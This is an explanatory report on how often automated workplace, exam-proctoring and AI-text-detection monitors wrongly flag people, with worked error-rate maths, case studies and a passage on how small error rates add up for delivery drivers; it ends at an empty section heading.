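# Error tolerance for AI systems that monitor and penalise human workers

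## Flags, penalties and the ways a monitor can be wrong

A workplace monitoring system, or *monitor*, uses sensors and software to observe people as they work and marks some of what it records as suspected rule violations. The term covers the whole system, whether it runs on a modern AI model or on a fixed rule inside a warehouse scanner. A *flag* is the monitor's mark on one event, shift, exam or post. A flag by itself harms nobody. The *penalty* comes afterwards, when an employer or a platform relies on flags to lower someone's score, withhold a bonus, suspend an account or end a job. Monitors make mistakes, so some people who did nothing wrong receive penalties, and whoever runs or regulates such a system has to decide how many wrongful penalties to accept.

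Monitoring systems vary widely. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, described a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments, then told her to spend less time with patients. Burger King has announced a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say please and thank you, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. In September 2025, *Digital Surveillance*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), listed common tools by workplace: screenshots, keystroke and voice monitoring for offices; app-based tracking and speed and braking sensors for driving; and scanners, cameras and wearable devices for warehouses.

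Estimates of how common these systems are range from a fifth of employees to nine in ten firms, mostly because the surveys ask different questions. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that 19% of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, looks at particular techniques. It finds that employers digitally log the working hours of 37% of EU workers, record the entry, exit or movements of 36% and watch 14% through cameras. The highest figures come from managers. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), based on a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, finds that 90% of US firms have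 at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. These figures include software that only draws up shift rotas, and many of the tools don't use AI.

Far fewer people face a monitor that can punish them. Across the OECD's six countries, 14% of firms have a tool for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% have one for rewarding good performance. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full results of the Commission's survey of 70,316 people, found that 7% of EU workers can lose shifts automatically if their rating drops too low. People who find work online through platforms are more exposed. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), a survey of almost 4,000 of them, more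 than 40% worked under a system of warnings, and between 20% and 27% used platforms that suspend or terminate accounts at once for substandard service. The surveys of workers may well underestimate these shares, since people can only report the monitoring they know about, and only about half of the respondents to the Commission's survey said their employer had explicitly told them about it.

### From observation to penalty

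A court case made public the rules that Amazon's French warehouses use to flag workers. Workers there use portable scanners that record the time of each scan. One indicator, which Amazon named the "stow machine gun", raises a flag when a worker scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them into storage. Another raises a flag when the scanner is inactive for more than ten minutes. In December 2023, France's data protection authority ruled these indicators unlawful and fined Amazon €32 million. Two years later, the country's highest administrative court accepted the indicators and cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports. The court upheld the objection that Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed to.

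How long an operator stores its flags matters because flags accumulate. A single fast scan means little, but a month of them adds up to a score that managers act on. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from a worker-advocacy group, says that such software gives employers new powers, including automatically adding up minor infractions and flagging infractions that no human manager would have noticed. An observation therefore becomes a flag, flags become a score, and the score leads to a penalty, which the worker sometimes contests.

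Several parties contribute to a penalty, and the one that causes an error is often not the one that suffers for it. The worker does the job and generates the data. Customers, passengers and clients add ratings and complaints, which some platforms feed into the same score. A software vendor usually writes the detection rule or trains the model. The employer or platform buys it, adjusts whatever settings the product allows and decides what a flag will lead to. A person may review the flag before the employer or platform imposes a penalty. Eight of the 11 organisations that GAO interviewed warned that employers could make employment decisions without such a review, and three said that some employers believe the tools make no mistakes.

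Contracting further obscures who is accountable. When delivery drivers in Colorado sued Amazon in 2023 over what they called excessive AI-assisted surveillance, the company replied that they worked for outside delivery firms, not for Amazon, Scientific American reports. Among managers in the OECD survey whose firms use such tools, the most common worry, cited by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong.

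A monitor can misread an event, or it can record the event accurately and lead to the wrong conclusion about the worker. A researcher told GAO that voice software in call centres may register more errors for workers with accents, even when they follow the script. GAO also gives the example of a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on the spot would have heard the reason, but a digital system may simply produce a reprimand. Because she did nothing wrong, her flag is as much a *false positive* as one caused by a misheard word. A vendor that tests only whether its sensor recorded the event correctly will miss every case like hers, and its published error rate will be lower than the one workers experience.

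### Four outcomes and four rates

A monitor that gives a yes-or-no answer can produce four outcomes. It can flag a real violation or miss one, and it can flag an innocent case or correctly leave it unflagged. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 shifts, of which 1% contain a real violation. It flags 90% of the shifts with a violation and 2% of the shifts without one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
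|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Four rates describe this table:

- The *base rate* is how common real violations are among everything the monitor looks at: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that the monitor flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
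- The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong: 198 of 288, or 69%.

The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse, and this confusion leads to a good deal of bad policy. Both rates use the same 198 mistaken flags, but the false-positive rate divides them by all innocent shifts, while the false discovery rate divides them by all flags. A manager who hears "2% false positives" may conclude that a flagged worker is 98% likely to be guilty, when the figure in this example is 31%. The figure is this low even though the monitor is working properly, because innocent shifts outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so flagging 2% of the innocent shifts produces more flags than catching nearly all the guilty ones.

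With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the relation is:

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

The false discovery rate depends mainly on the base rate of violations. If violations occurred in 10% of shifts, the same monitor would raise 900 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so only 17% of its flags would be wrong. If they occurred in one shift in a thousand, it would raise 9 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones, for a false discovery rate of 96%. A vendor therefore cannot honestly promise a false discovery rate without knowing the workplace's base rate. If a monitor deters violations, the base rate falls and a larger share of the remaining flags are mistakes.

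Overall accuracy, which vendors like to quote, is of little use. The monitor in the example judges 9,792 of 10,000 shifts correctly, or 97.9%, but a monitor that never flagged anyone would judge 99% correctly.

All of these quantities can describe penalties as well as flags, and the two sets of numbers may differ widely. If an employer acts only on flags that a careful reviewer has confirmed, there will be fewer wrongful penalties than wrongful flags. The 69% applies to penalties too when the employer acts on every flag.

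### Where to set the threshold

Most monitors produce a number, such as the minutes a scanner has been idle or a model's estimate of the probability that a driver is looking at a phone. The monitor raises a flag when that number exceeds a *threshold*, which someone has to choose. The table below shows how one monitor might perform at three thresholds on the same 10,000 shifts. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

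| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 97 | 495 | 84% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| High | 60% | 0.3% | 60 | 30 | 33% |

Compared with the middle setting, the low setting catches seven more violations but flags 297 more innocent shifts, while the high setting flags 168 fewer innocent shifts but misses 30 more violations. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a better monitor, such as one with a clearer camera angle or a scanner that also logs when the aisle is blocked.

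After the 2023 fine, Amazon said it would raise its idle-time warning in France from ten minutes to thirty, SecurityWeek reported. With that change, the system no longer flags workers whose scanners are idle for between ten and thirty minutes, whether they were waiting for a repair or had wandered off. This surely reduced the number of wrong flags, but it doesn't show whether the new threshold is better. That depends on how many workers of each kind were idle for that long and what happened to them after they were flagged.

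### The ladder of penalties

The mildest consequence is a coaching message, perhaps an automatic reminder or a word from a supervisor. The next is a lower performance score, which may have no further effect or may lose the worker better-paid tasks. Lost bonuses or lower pay, reduced hours or cancelled shifts, formal warnings, and suspension follow. The most severe is dismissal or, on a platform, permanent *deactivation*, the removal of a worker's access. This order is approximate. A week's suspension can hurt more or less than a lost bonus, and a quiet drop in rank may go on costing a worker money for months without the worker ever learning why. GAO lists most of these consequences among the possible effects when employers misread or misuse monitoring data.

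An operator's *tolerance* is the highest error rate it has decided, or has permission, to accept for a given penalty. Tolerances should differ across the ladder of penalties because the same mistake does more harm when the penalty is harsher. Suppose that each of the 288 flags in the example belongs to a different worker. If every flag triggers a coaching message, 90 people receive a reminder they needed and 198 receive one they did not, which wastes a minute of their time and perhaps annoys them. Many employers would accept that, and for a hazard such as drowsiness at the wheel they probably should. If every flag triggers dismissal, the same errors mean that the employer dismisses 198 people who broke no rule along with the 90 who did.

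Missed violations also cause harm, and the amount does not depend on the severity of the penalty. Little harm is done if a monitor fails to notice that a worker at a burger counter didn't say "thank you", but a passenger can die if it misses a drunk driver. This is a reason to set a low threshold where the danger is great, but not to dismiss people based on the resulting flags. The operator can use a flag to stop the vehicle immediately and take far longer to decide about the driver's job.

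Errors at one step can also carry over to another. An operator may tolerate many errors in its coaching messages because they do little harm. But if it stores those flags and adds them up, as Tung and colleagues describe, a flag that first led to a harmless reminder can later count as one of the five that justify a dismissal. The operator therefore has to set its error tolerance according to the penalty and apply it to every flag that contributed, including the old and trivial ones.

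### Why exam candidates and online creators belong here

Exam candidates and people who post online are mostly not employees, but they too can be penalised after software flags their behaviour. Exam-proctoring software watches a candidate through a webcam and flags a glance away from the screen or a second voice in the room. A teacher or an invigilator may look at the recording, and the penalty can be a cancelled result. On video and social media platforms, automated classifiers scan what people post, and a flag may lead to a removed post, lost advertising income or a closed account. For a creator who makes a living from an account, having it closed is close to losing a job. *The platformisation of work*, by Fernandez-Macias, Urzi Brancati and Wright, examined content-sharing platforms alongside labour platforms and regular workplaces in Spain and Germany.

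The practical reason to include exam monitoring and content moderation is that their errors are better documented. Researchers can ask some volunteers to cheat in a mock exam and others to sit it honestly, so they know which recordings show cheating. Large content platforms publish counts of removals, appeals and reversals. Employers seldom do anything comparable, and much of the public evidence on workplace errors consists of interviews and individual cases.

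How often webcam software flags honest people is some evidence of how often camera-based monitors do so elsewhere, if the task and conditions are similar enough. But the false discovery rate in an exam hall is almost no guide to the rate in a warehouse, because cheating in exams and rule-breaking on shifts have different base rates. Exposure also differs, because a candidate sits a handful of exams a year, while a driver may work 250 shifts under the same camera.

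## Measuring how often a monitor is wrong: evidence from exam proctoring

The rates in the example of 10,000 shifts were easy to calculate because the example stipulated which shifts contained a violation. Nobody who runs a real monitor has that information. An exam board can count the flags its software raises, but it doesn't know which candidates cheated, and if it had an easy and reliable way to find out, it wouldn't need the software. To estimate an error rate, it has to find some cases where it already knows the truth or can establish it with far more effort than usual.

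Exam boards, universities and researchers have used four methods to measure how often proctoring software is wrong: paying people to cheat, reviewing every flag, running the software on material that cannot contain a violation, and checking a sample of what it did not flag. No single method gives all the error rates, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

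### Planting violations

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in which 30 computer science students sat a mock exam. Proctorio is a browser extension that records a candidate's webcam, microphone and keystrokes and turns them into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The researchers asked six students to cheat by any technical means they could devise, and five to answer honestly but act nervously, to try to provoke false positives. The other 19 took the test normally.

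On its default settings, Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students. No recording reached 60, the score at which it rates a candidate as highly suspicious, and the highest score, 51, went to an honest student. Some of the cheats had looked up answers in a virtual machine, a simulated second computer, which the extension did not detect. Others got help over a voice call or a phone. To favour the software, the researchers then used their knowledge of who had cheated to adjust the settings for each cheat in turn, trying to get that student rated among the most suspicious fifth of the group. For three of the six, no combination of settings worked.

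Six staff members, who did not know which students were cheating, also reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheating student, whose friend was googling the questions and reading her the answers over voice chat. They also wrongly suspected one honest student. Their detection rate was one in six, and their false-positive rate was one in 24, or 4%.

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's detection rate is close to zero. Six cheats are too few to establish that, since a monitor that catches 39% of such cheats would still miss all six about one time in twenty. The experiment does show that Proctorio is not good at detecting this kind of cheating by people this skilled. The six were computer science students, who are better at it than most candidates, and they could compare ideas. They may also have been calmer than real cheats because no grade was at stake. On the other hand, the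 researchers steered them away from old-fashioned cheat sheets because those had proved virtually undetectable in an earlier informal trial.

Planting violations is the most direct way to measure a detection rate, but the result covers only the kinds of violation that the experimenters planted. This method also can't provide a false discovery rate for real exams, because the experimenters choose the base rate, which was one in five at Twente.

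### Reviewing every flag

In October 2020 California held its bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, online for the first time. According to the State Bar of California, 8,920 of the 9,301 candidates took it remotely. ExamSoft's software recorded them, and an AI tool marked possible anomalies, such as leaving the desk or placing a drink within view (Bloomberg Tax, *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*, 2021).

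The monitor flagged 3,190 candidates, or 36% of those who sat the exam online. After an initial staff review, the bar sent 432 of them a formal notice of a suspected violation. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports that by 8 January 2021 the bar had affirmed 47 of those notices and six were still pending. If the 47 affirmed cases were the only real violations, 3,143 of the 3,190 flags were wrong, which is a false discovery rate of 98.5%. If the bar later affirmed all six pending cases, the rate would still be 98.3%. Of the 432 candidates who received a notice, the bar had already dropped the cases against 379, or 88%.

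These figures depend on what the reviewers were looking for. The bar affirmed a notice only if it found "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020). Some candidates it cleared may have broken a rule without leaving enough proof, which would make the true false discovery rate lower. But the 47 also included people who had left the camera's view or had food and drink in the room, a spokeswoman said in Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). Their flags were correct because they had broken the exam rules, but the share of flags confirmed as cheating was below 1.5%.

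The notices covered problems such as eyes drifting out of the webcam's view and microphones failing. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay question. He spent nearly three hours on the phone seeking technical help, then received a notice for using an electronic device during the test. Like the housekeeper without towels, he had an explanation that wasn't in the recording.

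New York also used ExamSoft, and investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or 0.25%. California sent notices to 4.8%, a share 19 times as large. Differences in candidates' honesty are unlikely to explain that gap. The head of a rival software company, quoted in ABA Journal, thought it possible that some states had sent notices for harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that others ignored. A lawyer for several Californian candidates said the bar had sent notices without anyone watching the flagged recordings, but the bar says staff did review them. Either way, a count of confirmed violations reflects an institution's rules and reviewers as well as its software.

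A full review of flags gives the false discovery rate under real conditions, which is what an employer most needs to know before acting on a flag. It gives only a rough false-positive rate. If hardly any of the unflagged candidates had broken a rule, the software flagged about 35% of innocent candidates. The review can't give a detection rate, because reviewers never see the violations that the software missed.

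### Testing on people known to be innocent

Universities also use software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. These AI-text detectors are unusually easy to test for false positives, because any flag on a text written before chatbots existed is a mistake.

Vendors of AI-writing detectors advertise false-positive rates below 1%, and independent tests have largely confirmed this for the leading detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's own scale, Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. RoBERTa, an older open-source model, flagged 95%, so the error rate depends heavily on the detector. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI repeated the test on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Pangram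 and GPTZero flagged none, but Originality.ai flagged 19 passages, or 3.8%.

That is about 35 times the rate that Jabarian and Imas found for the same product. The two tests used different settings, different texts and probably different versions of the product. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes were on fiction by published short-story writers. The fiction in the earlier test, which made up half of the sample, came from novels published before 2000. Neither test included student essays, so a university that wants to know how often a detector will wrongly flag its own students' work needs to test it on old essays from similar students.

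Pooling easy and hard material can also make a detector look better than it will be in use. With thresholds tuned to each kind of text, GPTZero flagged 0.45% of Jabarian and Imas's novel excerpts, which averaged nearly 1,000 words, and 2.4% of the Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words. Even Pangram flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews of under 50 words.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. GPTZero can label a document "AI", "mixed" or "human", with low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found a very low false-positive rate for the "AI" label. The rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results were also counted. A vendor can truthfully quote the lower rate while its customers act on the broader set of labels.

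The more serious limitation is that innocent people write differently now than they did in 2015. Many students ask chatbots to tidy up their grammar, which some universities allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested AI detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that an AI model had lightly edited. At a threshold where Pangram flagged none of the originals, it flagged 64% of the edited versions. GPTZero flagged 38%. For lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% for Pangram and 49% for GPTZero.

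Whether those flags are false positives depends on the university's rules. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), a page for Pangram, defines a false positive as a human-written sample that the detector labels as AI. An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished is not clearly human-written or AI-written. If the university allows such polishing, a detector could wrongly flag most of the students who do it, and the vendor's claim of less than 1% false positives would still be true.

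Recent texts alone can't show how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, since nobody knows which of them were written without AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also found that the detectors flagged 9% to 15% of the unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of those flags may be errors, but some of the researchers may well have used a chatbot.

Known-innocent material contains no violations, so researchers have to add some to measure how many a detector misses. Epoch AI had three AI models write passages for the detectors to catch. The detectors almost always recognised text written from a simple prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% of passages when the models first saw five passages by a particular author and imitated the style. Testing only for false positives would not reveal that the software misses much more when a cheat makes slightly more effort.

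### How many innocent cases a test needs

A test that produces no false flags does not show that the false-positive rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is f, and the monitor looks at n innocent cases, each independent of the others. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%, because with any higher rate a clean result would be less likely than that. Taking logarithms gives

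n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − f) is very close to −f when f is small, the upper bound is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers, uses it in the same way: human reviewers found no genuine false alarms among 25 suspected ones, so the true share could still be as high as 12%.

| Test | Innocent cases | False flags | 95% upper bound (3/n) |
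|---|---|---|---|
| Proctorio, Bergmans and colleagues | 24 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Pangram, Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Enough to show a rate below 0.05% | 6,000 | 0 | 0.05% |

The Twente result is compatible with a monitor that wrongly flags one honest candidate in eight. To show that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one innocent case in 2,000, an operator needs to test about 6,000 innocent cases without any false flags. If one false flag turns up, the upper bound on the false-flag rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of innocent cases tested, and the operator needs roughly 9,500 cases to support the same claim. The operator also has to fix the size of the test beforehand, because otherwise it could keep running small tests and publish one that had no false flags.

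Jabarian and Imas compare detectors under several caps on the false-positive rate, the strictest being 0.01%. Their sample is large enough to show that Pangram meets a cap of 0.5%. But showing that a detector meets the 0.01% cap would take about 30,000 clean texts, and finding no false positives in 1,992 is compatible with a rate 15 times that cap.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but they often aren't. Epoch AI took five passages from each writer and acknowledges that these are not fully independent. If a writer's style causes a detector to misclassify one passage, it will probably misclassify the other four too. In the worst case, the sample is equivalent to only 99 independent cases, one per writer, and the upper bound is 3%. Workplace tests can have the same problem. If a camera's errors depend on the driver's face or the angle of the seat, 6,000 shifts worked by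 30 drivers are much closer to 30 independent cases than to 6,000.

### Auditing what the monitor left alone

There may be many more violations than monitors catch. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. The reviewers think even these figures are too low. The surveys cover a different population from bar candidates, and someone who admits to having cheated may not have cheated in a particular exam. Still, the percentages are so far above California's 0.5% of candidates that nobody should assume the unflagged recordings were free of violations.

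The only way to find a monitor's misses in live use is to check cases it did not flag. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) reports such a check at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. It covered Respondus Monitor, which gives each recording a low, medium or high priority for review. The researchers watched all 298 recordings still available and found possible cheating in 12. The software had given eight of those 12 a low priority, so an instructor who watched only the medium- and high-priority recordings would have found four. That is a detection rate of about a third, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 10% to 65%.

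Operators buy monitors because people can rarely check everything. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that looks for AI use in programming coursework, and reports 7,769 submissions in one term. The tool ranks students by suspicion, and staff start at the top. This approach will miss some cases, which the paper justifies on the grounds that a missed case harms only that student's learning, while a false accusation can do lasting damage. That may be a sensible choice, but it leaves the number of missed cases unknown. Staff could estimate it by checking a random sample of the students they would otherwise not reach.

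Such audits need large samples when violations are rare. In the example of 10,000 shifts, the monitor left 9,712 shifts unflagged, and ten of them contained a violation. An auditor who checks 300 of the unflagged shifts at random has a 73% chance of finding no violations. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged shifts, or about 97, could then contain a violation. Since the monitor caught 90 violations, its detection rate could be anywhere from 48% to nearly 100%. The operator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking a larger share of the shifts that scored just below the threshold, if it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the rate.

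An auditor can only count violations that a person can see. At Twente, staff reviewers missed five of the six cheaters, partly because laptop cameras show nothing below the chest. Watching whole recordings also bored the reviewers so much that they all switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted, and they at most spot-checked the lowest-scoring recordings. An audit done this way will miss the same kinds of violations as the monitor. Reviewers should get a mix of flagged and unflagged cases without the scores, and an operator can add a few staged violations to measure how many the reviewers miss.

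*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an audit that did not depend on flags. In a programming course where an AI system examined the students, reviewers checked sampled minutes of camera footage and found no violation in any sitting they covered. The camera software detected only whether somebody was present, so its output could not lead reviewers to particular students. But a review of sampled minutes can easily miss a glance at a phone, which takes a few seconds.

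### One university's record

Institutions seldom run any of these tests on themselves, so outsiders more often have to work from counts of accusations and dismissals. Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents obtained by the broadcaster ABC. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that ACU called those figures substantially overstated. ACU did not say how many students it had wrongly accused, but it said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which is about 1,500 if the disputed total is right.

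The actual false discovery rate could be higher or lower than the 25% implied by the dismissals, because ACU may have cleared some students who used AI and penalised some who did not. The dismissals also cover misconduct of every kind, and lecturers referred most cases after deciding that the work looked suspicious. Overturn rates have a similar weakness, because they cover only people who contest a penalty.

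ACU's guidance prohibited staff from using the Turnitin detector's score as the only evidence for an allegation, and the university told Bergin that it dismissed any such case immediately. But emails and documents obtained by ABC suggest that ACU regularly relied on the score alone. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her not getting a graduate job.

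ACU switched the detector off on 17 March 2025, as a pilot (ACU, 2025). Other universities have followed. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) lists the University of Waterloo in Canada, which dropped it in September 2025 because it was unreliable and risked wrongful accusations, and Curtin University in Australia, which dropped it in January 2026. The University of New England (UNE), also in Australia, switched it off in February 2026 because most of what it looked for was no longer a violation. UNE explains that under its new rules, students may use AI freely in ordinary coursework, and the assessments that verify their learning take place under controlled conditions.

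The spread of chatbots has also changed the base rate. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of the Australian submissions it processed between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). That figure includes any errors made by Turnitin's own detection system. But even if only 10% of submissions broke a university's rules, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would be wrong in 9% of its flags, compared with 69% at the 0.5% base rate suggested by California's affirmed cases.

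### Different errors for different groups

An average can hide a group for whom the monitor works badly. At Louisville, Yoder-Himes and colleagues sorted 357 students by skin tone and counted each student's flags in one exam. Students with darker skin had an average of 6.07 flags, compared with 1.91 for those with medium skin tones and 1.19 for those with lighter skin. The average over all students was about 2.1, so an instructor who saw only that figure would miss the higher rate among the 41 students in the darkest group. Women in that group had the most flags on average, 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin.

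The software often failed to find the faces of students with darker skin. It flagged them as missing from the frame 4.79 times per exam, compared with 0.83 times for students with lighter skin. The researchers checked the recordings to see whether differences in behaviour could explain the gap, and found no significant difference in cheating between the groups. None of the 12 students who may have cheated was Black, but 12 cases are too few to draw firm conclusions. These results are for the version that Louisville used in autumn 2020, and the company may have improved it since.

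*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) examined decisions that human proctors made with the help of AI signals, and found that the nationality of both the test taker and the proctor may affect who gets flagged, while gender and age do not. Disabled students have particular reason to worry, because proctoring software looks for unusual movement. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) lists fidgeting, going to the toilet and stimming (the repetitive movements that some autistic people make to calm themselves) among the behaviours that have led to false accusations. Its interviews with 16 disabled students suggest that fear of a flag makes students more anxious, and that the anxiety makes them move in ways that might attract one. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, and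 nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for disabled candidates.

The best-known disparity in AI-text detectors affects people who write in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. They flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. The detectors were reacting to plain, predictable wording, so using AI could make a student less likely to be flagged.

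Those detectors were from an earlier generation, and it is unclear how much of the gap remains. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin has reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, though Turnitin was evaluating its own product. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on non-native academic writing, but these are research models, not the commercial products that universities buy.

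Aformeziem describes cases from the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales. In one, a student had looked up synonyms because English was not their first language, and the university recorded this as an admission of using AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In another case, software twice flagged the work of an autistic student who had not used AI on either occasion. If a monitor flags someone because of how they write or move, a second flag adds almost no evidence of misconduct to the first.

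The rule of three applies to each group separately, so measuring errors by group multiplies the number of cases needed. If Respondus Monitor had flagged none of the 41 students with darker skin, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would still have been 7%. To show a rate below 0.05% for each of five groups, an operator needs 30,000 innocent cases, not 6,000. Few employers have that many, so they may have to pool their data or ask the vendor to do the testing before anyone can support a claim that the monitor is equally accurate for everyone.

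### Measuring again after an update

An error rate describes one version of a monitor at one setting. When Epoch AI tested detectors in June 2026, it recorded the version of each because makers can change their detectors without notice. An update may reduce errors overall while increasing them for a particular group, and a vendor that receives complaints about missed cheats may lower the threshold for flagging. Error rates can also change as students adopt new writing tools and newer AI models write differently. The detector Pangram missed 48% of passages in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated the style of scientific authors, compared with 12% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

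Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and the tools for evading them to keep overtaking each other, and recommend routine public audits similar to the stress tests that regulators impose on banks. An operator can start testing without waiting for a regulator. It can keep its planted violations and known-innocent recordings as a private test set, add recent cases, and run every new version on the set before acting on that version's flags. The set has to stay private because if a vendor trains its model on the test cases, the model will score very well on them, but the score won't show how accurate it is for anyone else.

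## How small error rates add up over many shifts: evidence from logistics

Tests of monitoring systems usually report errors per essay, recording or event. But a delivery driver works under the same camera every day, so even rare errors accumulate, and several together can trigger a penalty. An error rate that seems negligible for one event can make it likely that a driver who has broken no rule will be penalised within a month.

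### From one event to one driver

Suppose a camera scores 500 events a week for each driver, where an event is any occasion on which the software decides whether a violation took place, such as an approach to a stop sign or a glance away from the road. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) reports that Amazon's van cameras look for 16 kinds of violation, so 500 events a week would mean judging each kind about six times a shift. Suppose also that the software wrongly flags one innocent event in a thousand, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

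A driver who does nothing wrong can then expect one false flag every two weeks. The chance of at least one in any given week is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%.

Now suppose the operator imposes a penalty after three flags in four weeks. The camera scores 2,000 events in that time, and the average number of false flags, λ, is 2. When many events each carry the same small chance of error, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the number of errors closely follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of three or more is

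1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where the terms in the second bracket stand for no false flags, one and two. With λ = 2 the result is 32%, so about a third of faultless drivers would receive a penalty every four weeks. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, λ is 0.2 and the result is about 0.1%.

| False-positive rate per event | At least one false flag in a week | Three or more in four weeks | At least one penalty in a year |
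|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 32% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 8% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The last column divides the year into 13 separate four-week periods. An operator that checks the previous four weeks every day would penalise more people, because three flags within four weeks can be split between two of these periods.

Making the monitor ten times as accurate cuts wrongful penalties by a factor of about 280, because a penalty requires three rare mistakes to coincide. Conversely, if a software update doubles the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, which a small test would never detect, the share of faultless drivers who are penalised rises about sevenfold, to 0.8%.

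Even the lowest rate in the table adds up across a large workforce. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that about a quarter of a million drivers deliver for Amazon in the United States. If this invented rule applied to all of them and none broke a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would still produce nearly 300 wrongful penalties every four weeks.

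### When the errors fall on the same people

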